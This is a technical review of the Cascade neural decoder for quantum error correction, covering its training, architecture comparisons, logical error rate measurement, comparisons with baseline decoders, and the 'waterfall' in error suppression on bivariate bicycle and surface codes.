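Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient foundation decoders for fault-tolerant quantum computing* that averaging can discard parity information that the decoder needs, and they use an attention layer instead. Cascade averages only over the qubits of one logical operator, after many layers have combined the evidence. Its accuracy suggests that it loses little by averaging, though Gu and colleagues don't report testing other readouts.

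### The training recipe

Gu and colleagues generate the training examples with Stim, a fast simulator for error-correction circuits. Each example comes from a simulated memory experiment of R = d cycles under uniform circuit-level noise. It contains the syndrome and a label for each logical qubit indicating whether its value flipped. Stim produces new examples throughout training, so the network has no fixed data set to memorize.

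The loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is the binary cross-entropy. If the network gives probability q for a flip, the loss is −ln q when the flip happened and −ln(1 − q) when it didn't. When the network gives 99% to one answer, the loss is 0.01 if that answer is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. On average the loss is lowest when q equals the true probability of a flip given the syndrome, so training also encourages realistic confidence estimates. For codes with several logical qubits, the loss is the average over all of them.

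| | Surface code | Bivariate bicycle codes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical error rate in training | 0.7% | 0.55% |
| Number of blocks L | about d | up to 14 |
| Computing time for the largest network | about 200 GPU-hours (d = 19) | under 100 GPU-hours |

The times are for Nvidia's H200 graphics processor. Training runs for 80,000 steps of 3,328 examples each, or about 270 million examples, which is within the upper limit of 300 million that Gu and colleagues give. By their count, AlphaQubit needed two to three billion, plus extra training targets and several stages of fine-tuning. They train a separate network for each code and each size, and use a scaling rule that adjusts learning rates and starting weights to the network's width, so that the same settings work for all sizes. The final network uses a running average of the weights from the later steps, which smooths out random fluctuations.

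*CoDecoder* (2026), by other researchers, describes two re-implementations of Cascade, each trained once per setting. For the bicycle code with 72 data qubits, *CoDecoder* fits its noise model to the failure rates in the Cascade paper, so its results show that others can train such a network but don't independently confirm those rates.

### Why training uses high noise, and why it stalls

Training near the threshold gives the network plenty of hard examples, and what it learns carries over to lower noise because the same local patterns occur at every noise level, only less often when p is low. At p = 0.1%, where the decoder will have to work, almost all syndromes are easy, and a network that already handles the easy ones has little left to learn from. At Cascade's logical error rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ on the Gross code, with 12 logical qubits and 12 cycles per example, a network would get only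 about four of 300 million training examples wrong.

Gu and colleagues also found that a network that starts training at high noise with random initial weights can go a long time without doing better than chance. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a syndrome contains k separate clusters of events, each of which may or may not have flipped the logical value, and the network judges each cluster correctly 90% of the time. Its final answer is right if it makes an even number of mistakes, which has probability (1 + 0.8ᵏ)/2. That is 90% for one cluster, 55% for ten, and 50.1% for thirty. With many clusters, even a network that has learned a lot about each one scores barely better than chance, so the loss gives almost no direction for training.

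A three-stage curriculum solves this problem. The network first trains briefly at low noise, where errors are sparse and it soon does better than chance. The noise then rises steadily to the target level and stays there for the rest of training. The first two stages take up at most 2% of the steps, or 1,600 out of 80,000.

Yan and colleagues checked the outputs of stalled networks during training, because an accuracy of 50% could come from either random or constant answers. Their surface-code networks mostly gave constant answers, switching between "always flipped" and "never flipped", and stayed in this state longer at larger distances. After 2,000 steps at p = 0.5%, networks that started from random weights reached an accuracy of 92.7% at distance 11, 71.8% at distance 15, and 50.0% at distance 19. On the Gross code, each of the 12 outputs could get stuck separately.

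### Reusing a smaller network

Yan and colleagues instead propose training a network on a small code and using its weights as the starting point for a larger one. Their networks for distances 11, 15 and 19 all exceeded 99% accuracy within 750 training steps this way. The method also worked for going from the 72-qubit bicycle code to the Gross code. The Gross-code network reached 93.1% accuracy within 2,500 steps when it started from the smaller code's weights, compared with 52.5% after 1,500 steps when it started from random weights.

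The transfer depends on tying weights to relative positions, as Cascade's convolutions do. Yan and colleagues tested this on the bicycle codes. When they replaced each check's true neighbors (those that share data qubits with it) with the closest checks on the torus, the transferred network stayed near 50% for all 5,000 steps of the test. The same happened when they scaled the position labels to the size of the code, so that the same offset had a different label on each code. On the surface code, either change alone only slowed the learning.

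They call their networks "foundation decoders", which are large neural decoders trained at scale to learn patterns that carry over to related codes, and they count AlphaQubit and Cascade as earlier examples. Cascade is large but is trained from scratch for each code, so it fits only part of this definition. They also say that training such decoders already takes thousands of GPU-hours at modest distances. Cascade took 200 GPU-hours at distance 19, well below that range and below the 896 GPU-hours their own network needed at the same distance on a different GPU model.

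Transfer may matter more for bigger codes. In Yan and colleagues' fit up to distance 19, the computation needed to beat plain matching grows by a factor of 1.51 per unit of distance with transfer and 1.64 without. Over ten units, it grows 62-fold with transfer and 141-fold without. They used transfer to reach distance 25, beyond Cascade's largest surface code.

Their accuracy results are less impressive. At distance 19 and p = 0.3%, their network made 1.1 errors per 10⁸ cycles, compared with 1.3 for correlated matching. On the 72-qubit bicycle code at p = 0.1%, it made about half as many errors as Relay-BP, but the statistical uncertainty is large and each noise level needed a separate training run. For the Gross code, they report how fast the network learns but not its logical error rate. The work is better evidence about how to start training than about how accurate the final decoder can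 be.

### Convolution against attention

AlphaQubit's success with attention layers raises the question of whether Cascade should use them too. An attention layer uses the content of each pair of positions to calculate how strongly one should influence the other. Full attention does this for every pair, while local attention does it only for positions near each other.

Gu and colleagues compared convolution, local attention and full attention on a distance-15 surface code. All three networks had L = 8 blocks and width H = 256. They compared the networks at equal training computation because a step of full attention takes more computation. Convolution had the lowest final error rate and matched Tesseract. Local attention leveled off at a higher error rate, and full attention at a higher one still. Full attention also needed more computation to reach any given accuracy.

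Gu and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from locality, and the rest from using the same direction-dependent weights everywhere. The ranking is clear for these networks, but it doesn't rule out attention in general. Their local attention treats neighbors symmetrically, but attention layers can use relative positions, as Yan and colleagues' do. AlphaQubit 2 does very well with attention, although it trains on far more data.

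### How wide the network must be

For the width study, Gu and colleagues used the same code and depth and varied H. They trained every network at p = 13% and tested it at lower noise. Such a high p is possible because only the data qubits have errors here. They then fitted the exponent m in P_L ∝ pᵐ.

Narrow networks did reasonably well near the training noise, but at lower noise they fell behind even plain matching. The exponent rose with the width and leveled off around H = 64 at about 8, which is the value the distance formula (d + 1)/2 gives for d = 15. Networks wider than this still made fewer errors, but by a roughly constant factor at every noise level.

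Gu and colleagues say that small networks "memorize the training distribution". They can't be memorizing individual examples, because every example is new. More likely, a narrow network has room only for rules that work on the crowded syndromes typical of high noise, and some of these rules fail on sparse syndromes, where a good decoder should make almost no mistakes.

Both the architecture comparison and the width study used noise on the data qubits only, because training many networks then takes much less compute. They are therefore only indirect evidence about circuit-level noise. The distance formula describes the best possible exponent well under data-qubit noise, where the smallest fatal error sets are numerous, but a good decoder can do better than the formula under circuit-level noise, where those sets are rare. The leveling-off at H = 64 therefore doesn't show that 64 is wide enough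 for a real circuit, and the largest Gross-code network has H = 512. Gu and colleagues also tested networks of several sizes on the Gross code under circuit-level noise, which is more direct evidence, but they don't report a similar fit of the exponent against width there.

### Data or architecture?

Yan, Li and Du seem to disagree about the importance of architecture in *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (May 2026). They trained five kinds of network on surface codes of distance 3 to 9, under circuit-level noise at p = 0.5%, and varied the number of training examples from 100,000 to 25 million. They concluded that the amount of data matters more than the complexity of the architecture.

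Three of their designs use the geometry of the code: a three-dimensional convolutional network, a network that applies convolutions first in space and then along the sequence of measurements, and a transformer. Trained on 25 million examples at distance 9, all three failed in 0.47% to 0.49% of runs, compared with 0.64% for plain matching. Much more data brought little improvement. At distance 7, increasing the training set from 25 million to about 900 million examples lowered the failure rate of the space-then-sequence network from 0.61% to 0.56%.

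The other two designs did badly. One, a plain network that connects every input to every unit, has no information about the layout. It kept up at distances 3 and 5, but at distance 9, with five million examples, it failed in 16.9% of runs, 26 times as often as matching. The other, a learned version of BP, failed in 2.9% of runs at distance 5, against 1.6% for BP+OSD. Yan, Li and Du blame short loops in the surface code's network of checks. Their conclusion therefore holds only among designs that suit the code, which is close to Gu and colleagues' point about geometry.

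The two studies still differ on attention, for several possible reasons. The transformer in the May study begins with convolutional layers, which build in locality. It also had as much computing time as it needed. It took about 500 minutes to match plain matching at distance 9, while the convolutional network took 45, so convolution would have done better there too at equal computation. The May study also used much smaller codes than the distance-15 code in the Cascade comparison. For large codes and limited computation, the results of both studies favor convolution.

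The May study also supports training at a single high noise level. The space-then-sequence network, trained only at p = 0.5%, also beat plain matching at p = 0.2%. It failed in 0.01% of distance-7 runs, compared with 0.03% for matching. Further training at the lower noise levels changed its failure rates by less than 0.02 percentage points. But these tests only measure failure rates down to about one in 10,000 runs, far above the error rates in the Cascade paper.

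### How training goes wrong

| Problem | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled start | accuracy near 50%, with the same answer for every syndrome | begin at low noise or with a smaller code's weights |
| Memorized examples | low loss on the training data, high loss on new data | more examples, or new ones at every step |
| Network too narrow | good near the training noise, worse than plain matching at low noise | greater width |
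| No built-in geometry | good on small codes, much worse than matching on larger ones | convolution or another design that fits the layout |
| Mismatched neighbors | no benefit from a smaller code's weights | define neighbors by shared data qubits |
| Wrong noise model | good in simulation, poor on the real machine | simulate the machine's measured error rates |

A network can easily memorize a fixed data set. When Yan, Li and Du trained the convolutional network on 100,000 examples at distance 7, its loss fell almost to zero on those examples but was 0.56 higher on new ones. Training the same network on five million examples shrank the gap to about 0.01.

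Training on the wrong noise model can reduce accuracy even more. Yan, Li and Du tested a small network on data from Google's Sycamore processor, a superconducting chip. After training on uniform noise, the network failed in 34% of distance-3 runs and 48% of distance-5 runs, which is close to guessing. After training on a simulation of the chip's measured error rates, it failed in 6.8% and 11.6%, slightly less often than correlated matching. Fine-tuning the first network on 45,000 real runs lowered its failure rates to 9.3% and 20.1%. Cascade was trained only on uniform noise, so it would probably need retraining for a particular machine.

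Some of a decoder's weaknesses may not show up in training. BP+OSD fails on certain sets of just three flips on the Gross code, and a neural network could have similar weaknesses, since nothing guarantees that it corrects all small errors. At the noise level used for training, such sets cause a tiny share of failures, so they barely affect the loss. Yan, Li and Du found that the loss on new examples closely tracks the logical error rate, but they compared the two at the training noise level. Finding such weaknesses requires tests at low noise, with enough simulated runs for rare failures to appear.

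## Measuring the logical error rate

Gu and colleagues measured Cascade's accuracy on simulated memory experiments of R cycles, like those used for training. A shot fails if the decoder is wrong about at least one of the code's k logical qubits. The fraction of shots that fail is the block failure rate, P_block.

### From failed shots to an error rate

P_block grows with the length of the experiment and the number of logical qubits, so Gu and colleagues convert it to a rate per logical qubit per cycle. Suppose that each logical qubit flips independently with probability P_L in every cycle. Two flips cancel, so the qubit ends up wrong only if it flipped an odd number of times in R cycles, which has probability

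[1 − (1 − 2P_L)ᴿ] / 2.

A shot succeeds only if all k qubits come out right, so

1 − P_block = ([1 + (1 − 2P_L)ᴿ] / 2)ᵏ.

Solving for P_L gives

P_L = ½ [1 − (2(1 − P_block)^(1/k) − 1)^(1/R)].

When failures are rare, this simplifies to

P_L ≈ P_block / (kR).

With k = R = 12, the two forms agree to within 1% when at most 1% of shots fail. If half the shots fail, the exact form gives 0.49% and the short one 0.35%.

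For example, the re-implementation of Cascade in *CoDecoder* failed on 8,074 of 11 million shots of the 72-qubit bicycle code at p = 0.2%. That makes P_block about 7.3 × 10⁻⁴, and dividing by 12 logical qubits and 6 cycles gives a P_L of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵.

The conversion treats the logical qubits as independent, but one wrong correction can flip several of them. In *Certified decoding of quantum LDPC codes*, Krishnamoorthy, Gerhardt and colleagues (2026) ran one round of checks for the 72-qubit code on a very noisy IBM chip. After decoding, each logical qubit was wrong 34.9% of the time and 70.9% of shots failed. If the errors had been independent, more than 99% of shots would have failed. If a typical failure on the Gross code flips six of its 12 logical qubits, each qubit's error rate is about six times P_L. Ratios between decoders are less affected, because the same conversion applies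 to all of them.

Dividing by R also assumes that a logical error is equally likely in every cycle. Cascade's test runs last only R = d cycles, so the start and the final readout might affect the average. Jin and colleagues ran Rapids for up to 15,000 cycles on a distance-19 surface code, and its error rate per cycle stayed stable. Gu and colleagues define P_L as the rate of logical bit flips. Including logical phase flips would roughly double the rate if they are equally common.

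### How many shots it takes

For the Gross code, a P_L of 10⁻¹⁰ with k = R = 12 corresponds to a P_block of 1.44 × 10⁻⁸, or one failure in about 7 × 10⁷ shots. The statistical uncertainty of a count is roughly its square root, so 10 failures determine the rate to within about 32% and 100 failures to within 10%. Collecting 100 failures takes about 7 × 10⁹ shots.

Only a fast decoder can decode that many shots in a practical time. Tesseract takes up to a second per shot, so the test could take 220 years on one processor core. In *CoDecoder*'s tests, a large re-implemented Cascade network decoded the 72-qubit code in about 44 microseconds per shot on a graphics processor handling thousands of shots at once. The Gross code has twice as many checks and needs twice as many cycles, so a shot should take roughly 180 microseconds. The same test would take about two weeks on one graphics processor,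 or a day on 14.

Researchers with slower decoders have to stop at higher error rates or extrapolate. *First fault-tolerant quantum memory demonstration for a generalized superfast encoding* (2026) uses the short form of the formula with R = d. It omits the lowest noise level for one code because the simulation produced few or no failures there. *Quantum error correction at ultra-low overhead* (2026) fits a curve to failure counts, some as small as 17 in 2,000 shots. At very low noise, the curve has to follow the power d/2 regardless of the data, so it can't show whether the true error rate falls faster or slower.

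### Results on the bicycle codes

The table gives approximate results for the Gross code at p = 0.1%. The rates for Relay-BP and BP+OSD follow from the ratios that Gu and colleagues report.

| Decoder | P_L | Errors relative to Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |
| Tesseract | about the same | comparable |
| Relay-BP | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 17 times as many |
| BP+OSD | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4,000 times as many |

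The headline factor of 17 is therefore Cascade's advantage over Relay-BP on the Gross code at one noise level. It doesn't apply to comparisons with matching on surface codes or with Tesseract.

Gu and colleagues are inconsistent about how Cascade's accuracy compares with Tesseract's. In the main text of their paper, they call the two decoders' accuracy on the Gross code "comparable", but in a figure caption and on their project page, they claim that Cascade makes fewer errors on every bicycle code where they could run Tesseract. The cautious reading is that the two are about equally accurate and that Cascade's real advantage is speed.

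On the smaller ⟦72, 12, 6⟧ code, Cascade also made fewer errors than BP+OSD and Relay-BP. On the larger ⟦288, 12, 18⟧ code, it reached a P_L of about 10⁻¹⁰ at p = 0.2%, so with twice as many qubits as the Gross code, it tolerated twice the noise at the same logical error rate. Without Tesseract results for this larger code, or BP+OSD results at the lower noise levels, it isn't clear how close Cascade comes to the best possible accuracy.

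### Results on surface codes

For surface codes, Gu and colleagues ran each decoder at p = 0.2% on distances from 7 to 19 and fitted

P_L ∝ Λ^(−⌊(d + 1)/2⌋).

Going from distance 7 to distance 19 takes six steps of two, so the total improvement over that range is Λ⁶.

| Decoder | Λ | Reduction in P_L from d = 7 to d = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| MWPM | 5.0 | 16,000-fold |
| Correlated MWPM | 7.8 | 230,000-fold |
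| Cascade | 8.4 | 350,000-fold |
| Tesseract | 9.1 | 570,000-fold |

Over these distances, Cascade's advantage over plain matching grows by a factor of about 22, but its advantage over correlated matching grows by only about 1.6. Tesseract improves relative to Cascade by a similar factor of 1.6. *CoDecoder*'s simulations at distance 13 also show a modest gap between Cascade and correlated matching, which failed 26% more often than the re-implemented Cascade at p = 0.6% and 30% more often at p = 0.35%. Anyone who already uses correlated matching on a surface code has much less to gain from Cascade than the results on the Gross code might suggest.

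### The choice of baselines

The ratio between two decoders' logical error rates depends on how well each was set up. Gu and colleagues tuned Relay-BP using the procedure its designers recommend. They ran BP+OSD on the default settings of a standard package, with 30 rounds of BP. They ran Tesseract in its "short-beam" configuration, which is faster but less thorough.

The factor of 4,000 over BP+OSD is thus the least informative result. Better settings might reduce it, and the numerical fault that Fregona and colleagues found is another reason for caution at low noise. Most of the gap also comes from BP+OSD's weakness. Cascade makes 17 times fewer errors than Relay-BP in this test, so Relay-BP makes about 235 times fewer than BP+OSD. *Breaking the bicycle frame* (2026) reports a similar 328-fold gap between those two decoders on a ⟦128, 16, 12⟧ code, but only a 3.1-fold gap on a ⟦48, 8, 6⟧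 code.

The comparison with Relay-BP is fairer, but the Cascade paper's note on settings doesn't specify whether the team ran the joint version, which is about ten times more accurate. On the Gross code at p = 0.1%, Jin and colleagues' most accurate Rapids network made 16 times fewer errors than a real-time version of Relay-BP that treats the two error types separately. It also beat the joint version, by a smaller margin. Since Rapids gives up some accuracy to fit on a chip, Cascade very likely beats joint Relay-BP too, though perhaps not by a factor of 17.

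Tesseract is a sensible benchmark for near-optimal accuracy. *Probing the real-time decoding accuracy bounds in trapped ion architectures* (2026) compares four decoders on five bicycle codes and finds Tesseract the most accurate, ahead of Relay-BP, which doesn't always converge. But Tesseract can miss the best answer when it searches with a short beam, so matching its accuracy doesn't prove that Cascade is optimal.

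### Comparisons by other groups

Gökduman, Guyot and Pfister plotted Cascade beside their own decoder in *Chromatic Block-Gibbs p-Bit Decoding of QLDPC Codes* (October 2026). Their decoder is built on p-bits, which are random bits with an adjustable bias. It starts with many complete guesses about which errors occurred, then repeatedly redraws individual bits at random while gradually raising the penalty for disagreeing with the syndrome. It stops when a guess matches the syndrome. The version in the table uses the correlations between bit and phase flips.

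| Code | p | P_L of the p-bit decoder | Comparison with Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟦72, 12, 6⟧ | 0.1% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 times fewer errors |
| Gross code | 0.3% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | about 2 times fewer errors |
| ⟦288, 12, 18⟧ | 0.4% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | more errors |

Gökduman and colleagues describe the two decoders as on par overall on the Gross code. They don't claim that their method is faster, since it can need far more computation than BP. Their result at p = 0.3% also does not change the headline figure at p = 0.1%.

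However, the curves may not describe the same noise. Gökduman and colleagues used the circuits published with Relay-BP. *CoDecoder* notes that Cascade's code and trained networks aren't public, so the Cascade curve in the p-bit paper most likely comes from the published results. *CoDecoder* also notes that the Cascade paper doesn't fully specify its noise model. To reproduce the failure rates that Gu and colleagues give for other decoders on the 72-qubit code, *CoDecoder* had to add noise after resets and before measurements, and make the final readout noisy. If that reconstruction is right, Cascade was tested under harder conditions than the p-bit decoder.

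Tesseract's rankings support the same conclusion. In the p-bit comparison, Tesseract makes about 1.4 times fewer errors than Cascade on the 72-qubit code, but in the Cascade paper's figure, Cascade makes fewer errors than Tesseract. Error rates on this code rise roughly as p⁴, so noise that was effectively 50% stronger would account for the whole 4.7-fold gap. The p-bit results therefore show that Cascade has a serious rival in accuracy on the two smaller codes, but they don't establish which decoder is better.

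*CoDecoder*'s re-implementation of Cascade is the closest thing to a replication. On the 72-qubit code, the published error rates are 2% to 5% higher than the re-implemented network's at p = 0.1% to 0.3%, and 19% lower at 0.4%. This is only a partial check, because the fitted noise model is based on 17 to 20 Tesseract failures. But the fit used the other decoders' rates and not Cascade's, so the close agreement at low noise is encouraging. The check doesn't cover the Gross code, because *CoDecoder* includes no Cascade network for it.

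The same work shows that Cascade isn't optimal. *CoDecoder* pairs the re-implemented Cascade with a small network that scores each of the 4,096 possible combinations of logical flips. It uses the small network's prediction for shots where that network's confidence is high. For the rest, it combines the two networks' scores whenever their predictions differ. On the 72-qubit code, the pair failed 14% to 18% less often than Cascade alone, so an ideal decoder would avoid at least that share of Cascade's failures. On the distance-13 surface code, which has only one logical qubit, the improvement was 1% to 2%.

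### No proven minimum of corrected errors

The main objection to a neural decoder is that, unlike matching, it isn't proven to correct all small sets of errors. If it consistently failed on some pattern of two or three faults, there would be an error floor. The objection matters most for surface codes, where matching is a good alternative, because the other practical decoders for the Gross code have no such guarantee either.

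Gu and colleagues tested for this by lowering p until P_L reached about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and P_L kept falling with no sign of a floor. They call this "strong evidence" that the network has no such blind spots. The test does rule out any flaw large enough to dominate at the noise levels of today's best machines, the most important case in practice.

A smaller flaw could still escape it. Suppose that Cascade always decodes one arrangement of three faults in two-qubit gates incorrectly. Each specific two-qubit error has probability p/15, so at p = 0.1% the arrangement has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³ at a given place and time. It could occur at 72 positions in each of 12 cycles, adding about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per shot. That is less than 2% of Cascade's total failure rate, far too little to notice among 100 failures.

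At p = 0.01%, the same flaw would cause nearly all of the logical errors. Its contribution to P_L would shrink only 1,000-fold, to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, while the other failures would fall to 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ or less if they follow Gu and colleagues' fitted curve. The flaw would still hardly matter on the Gross code, since large algorithms need error rates between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹². It would matter more on larger codes, where designers may rely on error rates too low to check by simulation.

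One could instead test small sets of faults systematically, as Fregona and colleagues did for BP+OSD with perfect checks. But under circuit-level noise, Gökduman and colleagues count 67,824 distinct faults in 12 cycles of the Gross code, which makes 2.3 billion pairs and about 5 × 10¹³ sets of three. At 180 microseconds per set, one graphics processor could check all the pairs in five days, but the sets of three would take about 300 years. Sets of four, which an ideal decoder should also correct if the circuit distance is 10, would take far too long to check.

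### What certified decoding offers instead

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues instead certify individual answers. Their decoder uses random sampling to estimate, for each candidate combination of logical flips, the total probability of the error patterns that would produce it. It uses the same random numbers for every candidate, so part of the sampling error cancels when the candidates are compared. It then resamples the results many times and certifies the leading candidate only if its lead over every other candidate holds up.

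They checked the certificates on the 72-qubit code with perfect checks, where an exact calculation is possible and takes 5 to 26 seconds per syndrome on average. The decoder certified 231 of 240 decisions, and all 231 matched the exact answer. With a sample of that size, the true rate of wrong certificates could still be as high as about 1.3%.

The exact calculation isn't feasible on the Gross code, and a faster approximation made 49 of 60 correct decisions wrong. With perfect checks, the sampling method certified 94% to 99% of decisions on that code. Under circuit-level noise, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues tested it only on the smaller codes. On the 72-qubit code, it took about 52 seconds per decision and certified all 720 decisions, but it compared only 13 of the 4,096 possible answers each time.

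A certified answer is the most probable one, but it can still be wrong. At the highest noise level tested on the 72-qubit code, about 14% of certified decisions were wrong because the syndrome itself was misleading. The certificate also depends on the noise model. In a surface-code experiment on an IBM chip, the decoder certified 96% of its decisions even though detection events were three times as frequent as the model predicted.

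Certified decoding therefore can't replace a proof that a decoder corrects all small errors, and it is far too slow to check billions of shots. It could help examine the roughly one hundred shots that Cascade gets wrong in a long test. If the certified answer for one of those shots is correct, a better decoder could have avoided that failure. Using this method on the headline result would first require showing that the certificates work on the Gross code under circuit-level noise.

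## Finding the waterfall and checking it

According to the distance formula, halving the physical error rate p should cut the Gross code's logical errors by a factor of 64. In the waterfall that Gu and colleagues found, logical errors with Cascade fall with nearly the eleventh power of p, so halving p cuts them by a factor of about 1,800. The term "waterfall" comes from classical coding theory. The curve flattens again at lower noise, so extending the steep slope to that range would underestimate the errors.

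### Where the two slopes come from

A minimal failure mode is a set of faults that defeats the decoder although no smaller part of it does. Its weight w is the number of faults in it. Every failed run contains at least one such set. If each fault has probability p, a given set of weight w occurs with probability pʷ, and adding up the sets gives

P_L ≈ Σ N(w) pʷ,

where N(w) is the number of minimal failure modes of weight w, scaled to one logical qubit and one cycle. The sum counts a run twice if it contains two failure modes, and it ignores extra faults that happen to rescue the decoder, so it is only an approximation.

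The distance formula keeps only the term with the smallest w. That term always dominates at low enough noise, but the noise required may be far below what a real machine can reach. An imaginary device might have 1,000 possible faults, with 10 fatal sets of three faults and 10 billion fatal sets of six. The 1,000 faults can form about 170 million sets of three and 1.4 × 10¹⁵ sets of six, so only about one in 140,000 sets of six is fatal.

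| p | Three-fault failures | Six-fault failures | Total | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 6.0 |
| 0.2% | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 |
| 0.05% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.3 |
| 0.01% | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹¹ | 3.0 |

The local slope is the exponent m for which P_L ∝ pᵐ near that value of p. Differentiating the sum shows that it equals the average weight of the failure modes at work:

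m(p) = Σ w N(w) pʷ / Σ N(w) pʷ.

A slope of about 11 therefore means that a typical failure involves about 11 faults. Lowering p makes large sets of faults rarer relative to small ones, so the average number of faults per failure falls and the curve gets shallower. Someone who measured the imaginary device only near 1% and extended the slope of 6 down to 0.01% would predict a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁴, which is a thousand times too low.

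The failure modes depend on the decoder as well as the code. Suppose a worse decoder fails on 10,000 sets of three faults instead of 10. The two terms are then equal at p = 1% instead of 0.1%, and the slope is already close to 3 at 0.2%. Six-fault failures are as common as before, but three-fault failures outnumber them below 1%. Gu and colleagues use this argument to explain why BP+OSD never shows the waterfall.

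### The fit to the Gross code

Gu and colleagues describe the curve for their largest Gross-code network under circuit-level noise as the sum of two power laws, with exponents of 10.8 at moderate noise and 6.4 at very low noise. BP+OSD has a single slope of 5.4. The exponents needn't be whole numbers because they are averages over failure modes of different weights. From the shape of the curve, they infer that the code has few failure modes near the minimum weight and a great many above it, but they don't report N(w).

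They don't state in the text where the two terms cross, but published error rates allow a rough estimate. In the comparison by Gökduman and colleagues, Cascade's error rate at p = 0.3% is about twice the p-bit decoder's, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷. At 0.1% it is about 10⁻¹⁰. The rate falls by a factor of about 3,400 while p falls by a factor of three, which gives an average exponent of 7.4. An exponent of 10.8 over the whole interval would have given a factor of 140,000. If the two fitted terms add up to the published rate at both points, they cross near p = 0.25%, and the steep term accounts for only a few percent of the failures at 0.1%.

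If this estimate is right, a machine with 0.1% noise is already past the waterfall. It still benefits from the large drop in error rate across the waterfall, but further hardware improvements will reduce the error rate less than the steep slope suggests. The data for the shallower slope are limited. If the lowest rate that Gu and colleagues report, 2 × 10⁻¹¹, is for the Gross code, it corresponds to a p of about 0.08%, so they have no measurements deep in the distance-limited regime.

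### Why simple noise hides it on the surface code

The surface code shows no waterfall when errors occur only on the data qubits. In Gu and colleagues' width study, even the good networks only reached the exponent that the distance formula predicts. This is because of the code's logical operators, which are sets of errors that pass every check but change the stored value. The smallest ones are the shortest paths across the grid, and there are so many of them that the lowest-weight failures dominate.

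*Fail fast* (Beverland, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) shows how much codes differ in their number of smallest logical operators. At distance 12, the rotated toric code, a surface code whose edges join, has 144 data qubits, the same as the Gross code. But it has 11,100 smallest logical operators of one type, compared with 1,884 for the Gross code. At distance 18 the toric code has 875,178, while only 336 were found for the ⟦288, 12, 18⟧ code. For the distance-12 toric code with data-qubit noise at p = 0.5%, failures with the minimum of six flips already dominate.

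Under circuit-level noise, the faults in a smallest possible failure must occur at particular places and times, so such failures make up a smaller share of the total. Beverland and colleagues estimate that a distance-12 surface code run for 12 cycles has 3.1 × 10¹⁷ six-fault failures per error type. At p = 0.1%, these contribute about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ to the failure rate per cycle, counting both error types. A common rule of thumb for the surface code, 0.1 × (p/1%)^(d/2), gives a total rate of 10⁻⁷. If the rule is roughly right, sets of more than six faults cause about 95% of the failures.

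Gu and colleagues also see signs of a waterfall in their surface-code results. In the standard model, the suppression factor Λ equals the threshold divided by p. At p = 0.2%, Cascade's Λ of 8.4 would imply a threshold of 1.7% and Tesseract's 9.1 a threshold of 1.8%, well above the usual value of about 1%. They argue that thresholds alone can't explain such differences, and that the better decoders gain by correcting the numerous high-weight errors. This evidence is less direct than the Gross-code curve because it comes from varying the distance at one noise level, while the waterfall concerns the slope as p changes.

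### Counting the smallest failures

Beverland and colleagues at IBM published their study about five months before the Cascade paper. They counted the lowest-weight failures of the Gross code directly, which gives an independent check on Cascade's results.

The count begins with logical operators of the measuring circuit, which are sets of faults that trigger no detection event but flip the logical value. The smallest that Beverland and colleagues found for the Gross code have ten faults. If one of these is split into two halves of five, both halves produce the same syndrome, because together they trigger no detection event, but they differ in their effect on the logical value. A decoder gives only one answer per syndrome, so it must be wrong about at least one half.

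The researchers found these operators by repeatedly giving a decoder an extra constraint that only a logical flip can satisfy, and used the code's symmetries to generate more operators from each one. This produced 3,456 distinct operators per error type. They then grouped the halves of these operators by syndrome, assumed that an ideal decoder picks the answer shared by the most halves in each group, and counted the remaining halves as failures.

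Beverland and colleagues count faults in units of p/15, which is the probability of one specific error in a two-qubit gate. A measurement error has probability p, so it counts as 15 separate faults. In these units they found 9.54 × 10¹¹ five-fault failures per error type, which is only about one in two trillion of all possible sets of five. At p = 0.1%, the arithmetic is:

- The probability of one set is (p/15)⁵ = (6.7 × 10⁻⁵)⁵ = 1.3 × 10⁻²¹.
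- Multiplying by 9.54 × 10¹¹ gives 1.26 × 10⁻⁹ failures per run of 12 cycles.
- Dividing by 12 cycles and 12 logical qubits gives 8.7 × 10⁻¹².
- Doubling this to cover both error types gives 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹.

Cascade's error rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ is six times the last figure, so it passes the check, because it isn't below the rate that the smallest failures alone would produce. But Gu and colleagues count only logical bit flips, so 8.7 × 10⁻¹² is a fairer comparison. On that basis, these five-fault failures make up about 9% of Cascade's errors. The rest come from larger sets of faults, or from five-fault sets that an ideal decoder would have corrected.

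The estimate depends on several assumptions, which don't all bias it in the same direction. Beverland and colleagues decode bit flips and phase flips separately, while Cascade can use correlations between the two types of check. A two-qubit gate has four possible errors that one type of check can't distinguish, and three of them normally trigger the other type too. If all five faults were in such gates, only about one combination in 1,000 would trigger none of the other checks. For a decoder that uses both types, the true contribution could therefore be far below 8.7 × 10⁻¹².

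The list of operators may be incomplete, and including any missing ones would raise the count. The calculation also assumes that other faults don't change the outcome. At p = 0.1%, an average run contains about 12 faults that affect one type of check, so a "five-fault failure" usually means five fatal faults among several harmless ones.

The exponent is better supported than the count. *Certifying quantum code and circuit distances at scale* (Cheng, Guo and Pan, 2026) confirms that the standard circuit has a distance of exactly 10. Any decoder, whether or not it uses both types of check, must therefore fail on some sets of five faults, and the slope must eventually fall to 5 or below. Gu and colleagues compare their lower exponent of 6.4 with the 6 that follows from the code distance of 12. The two values are probably close by coincidence, and 6.4 probably reflects a mixture of failures from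 five faults and from somewhat larger sets.

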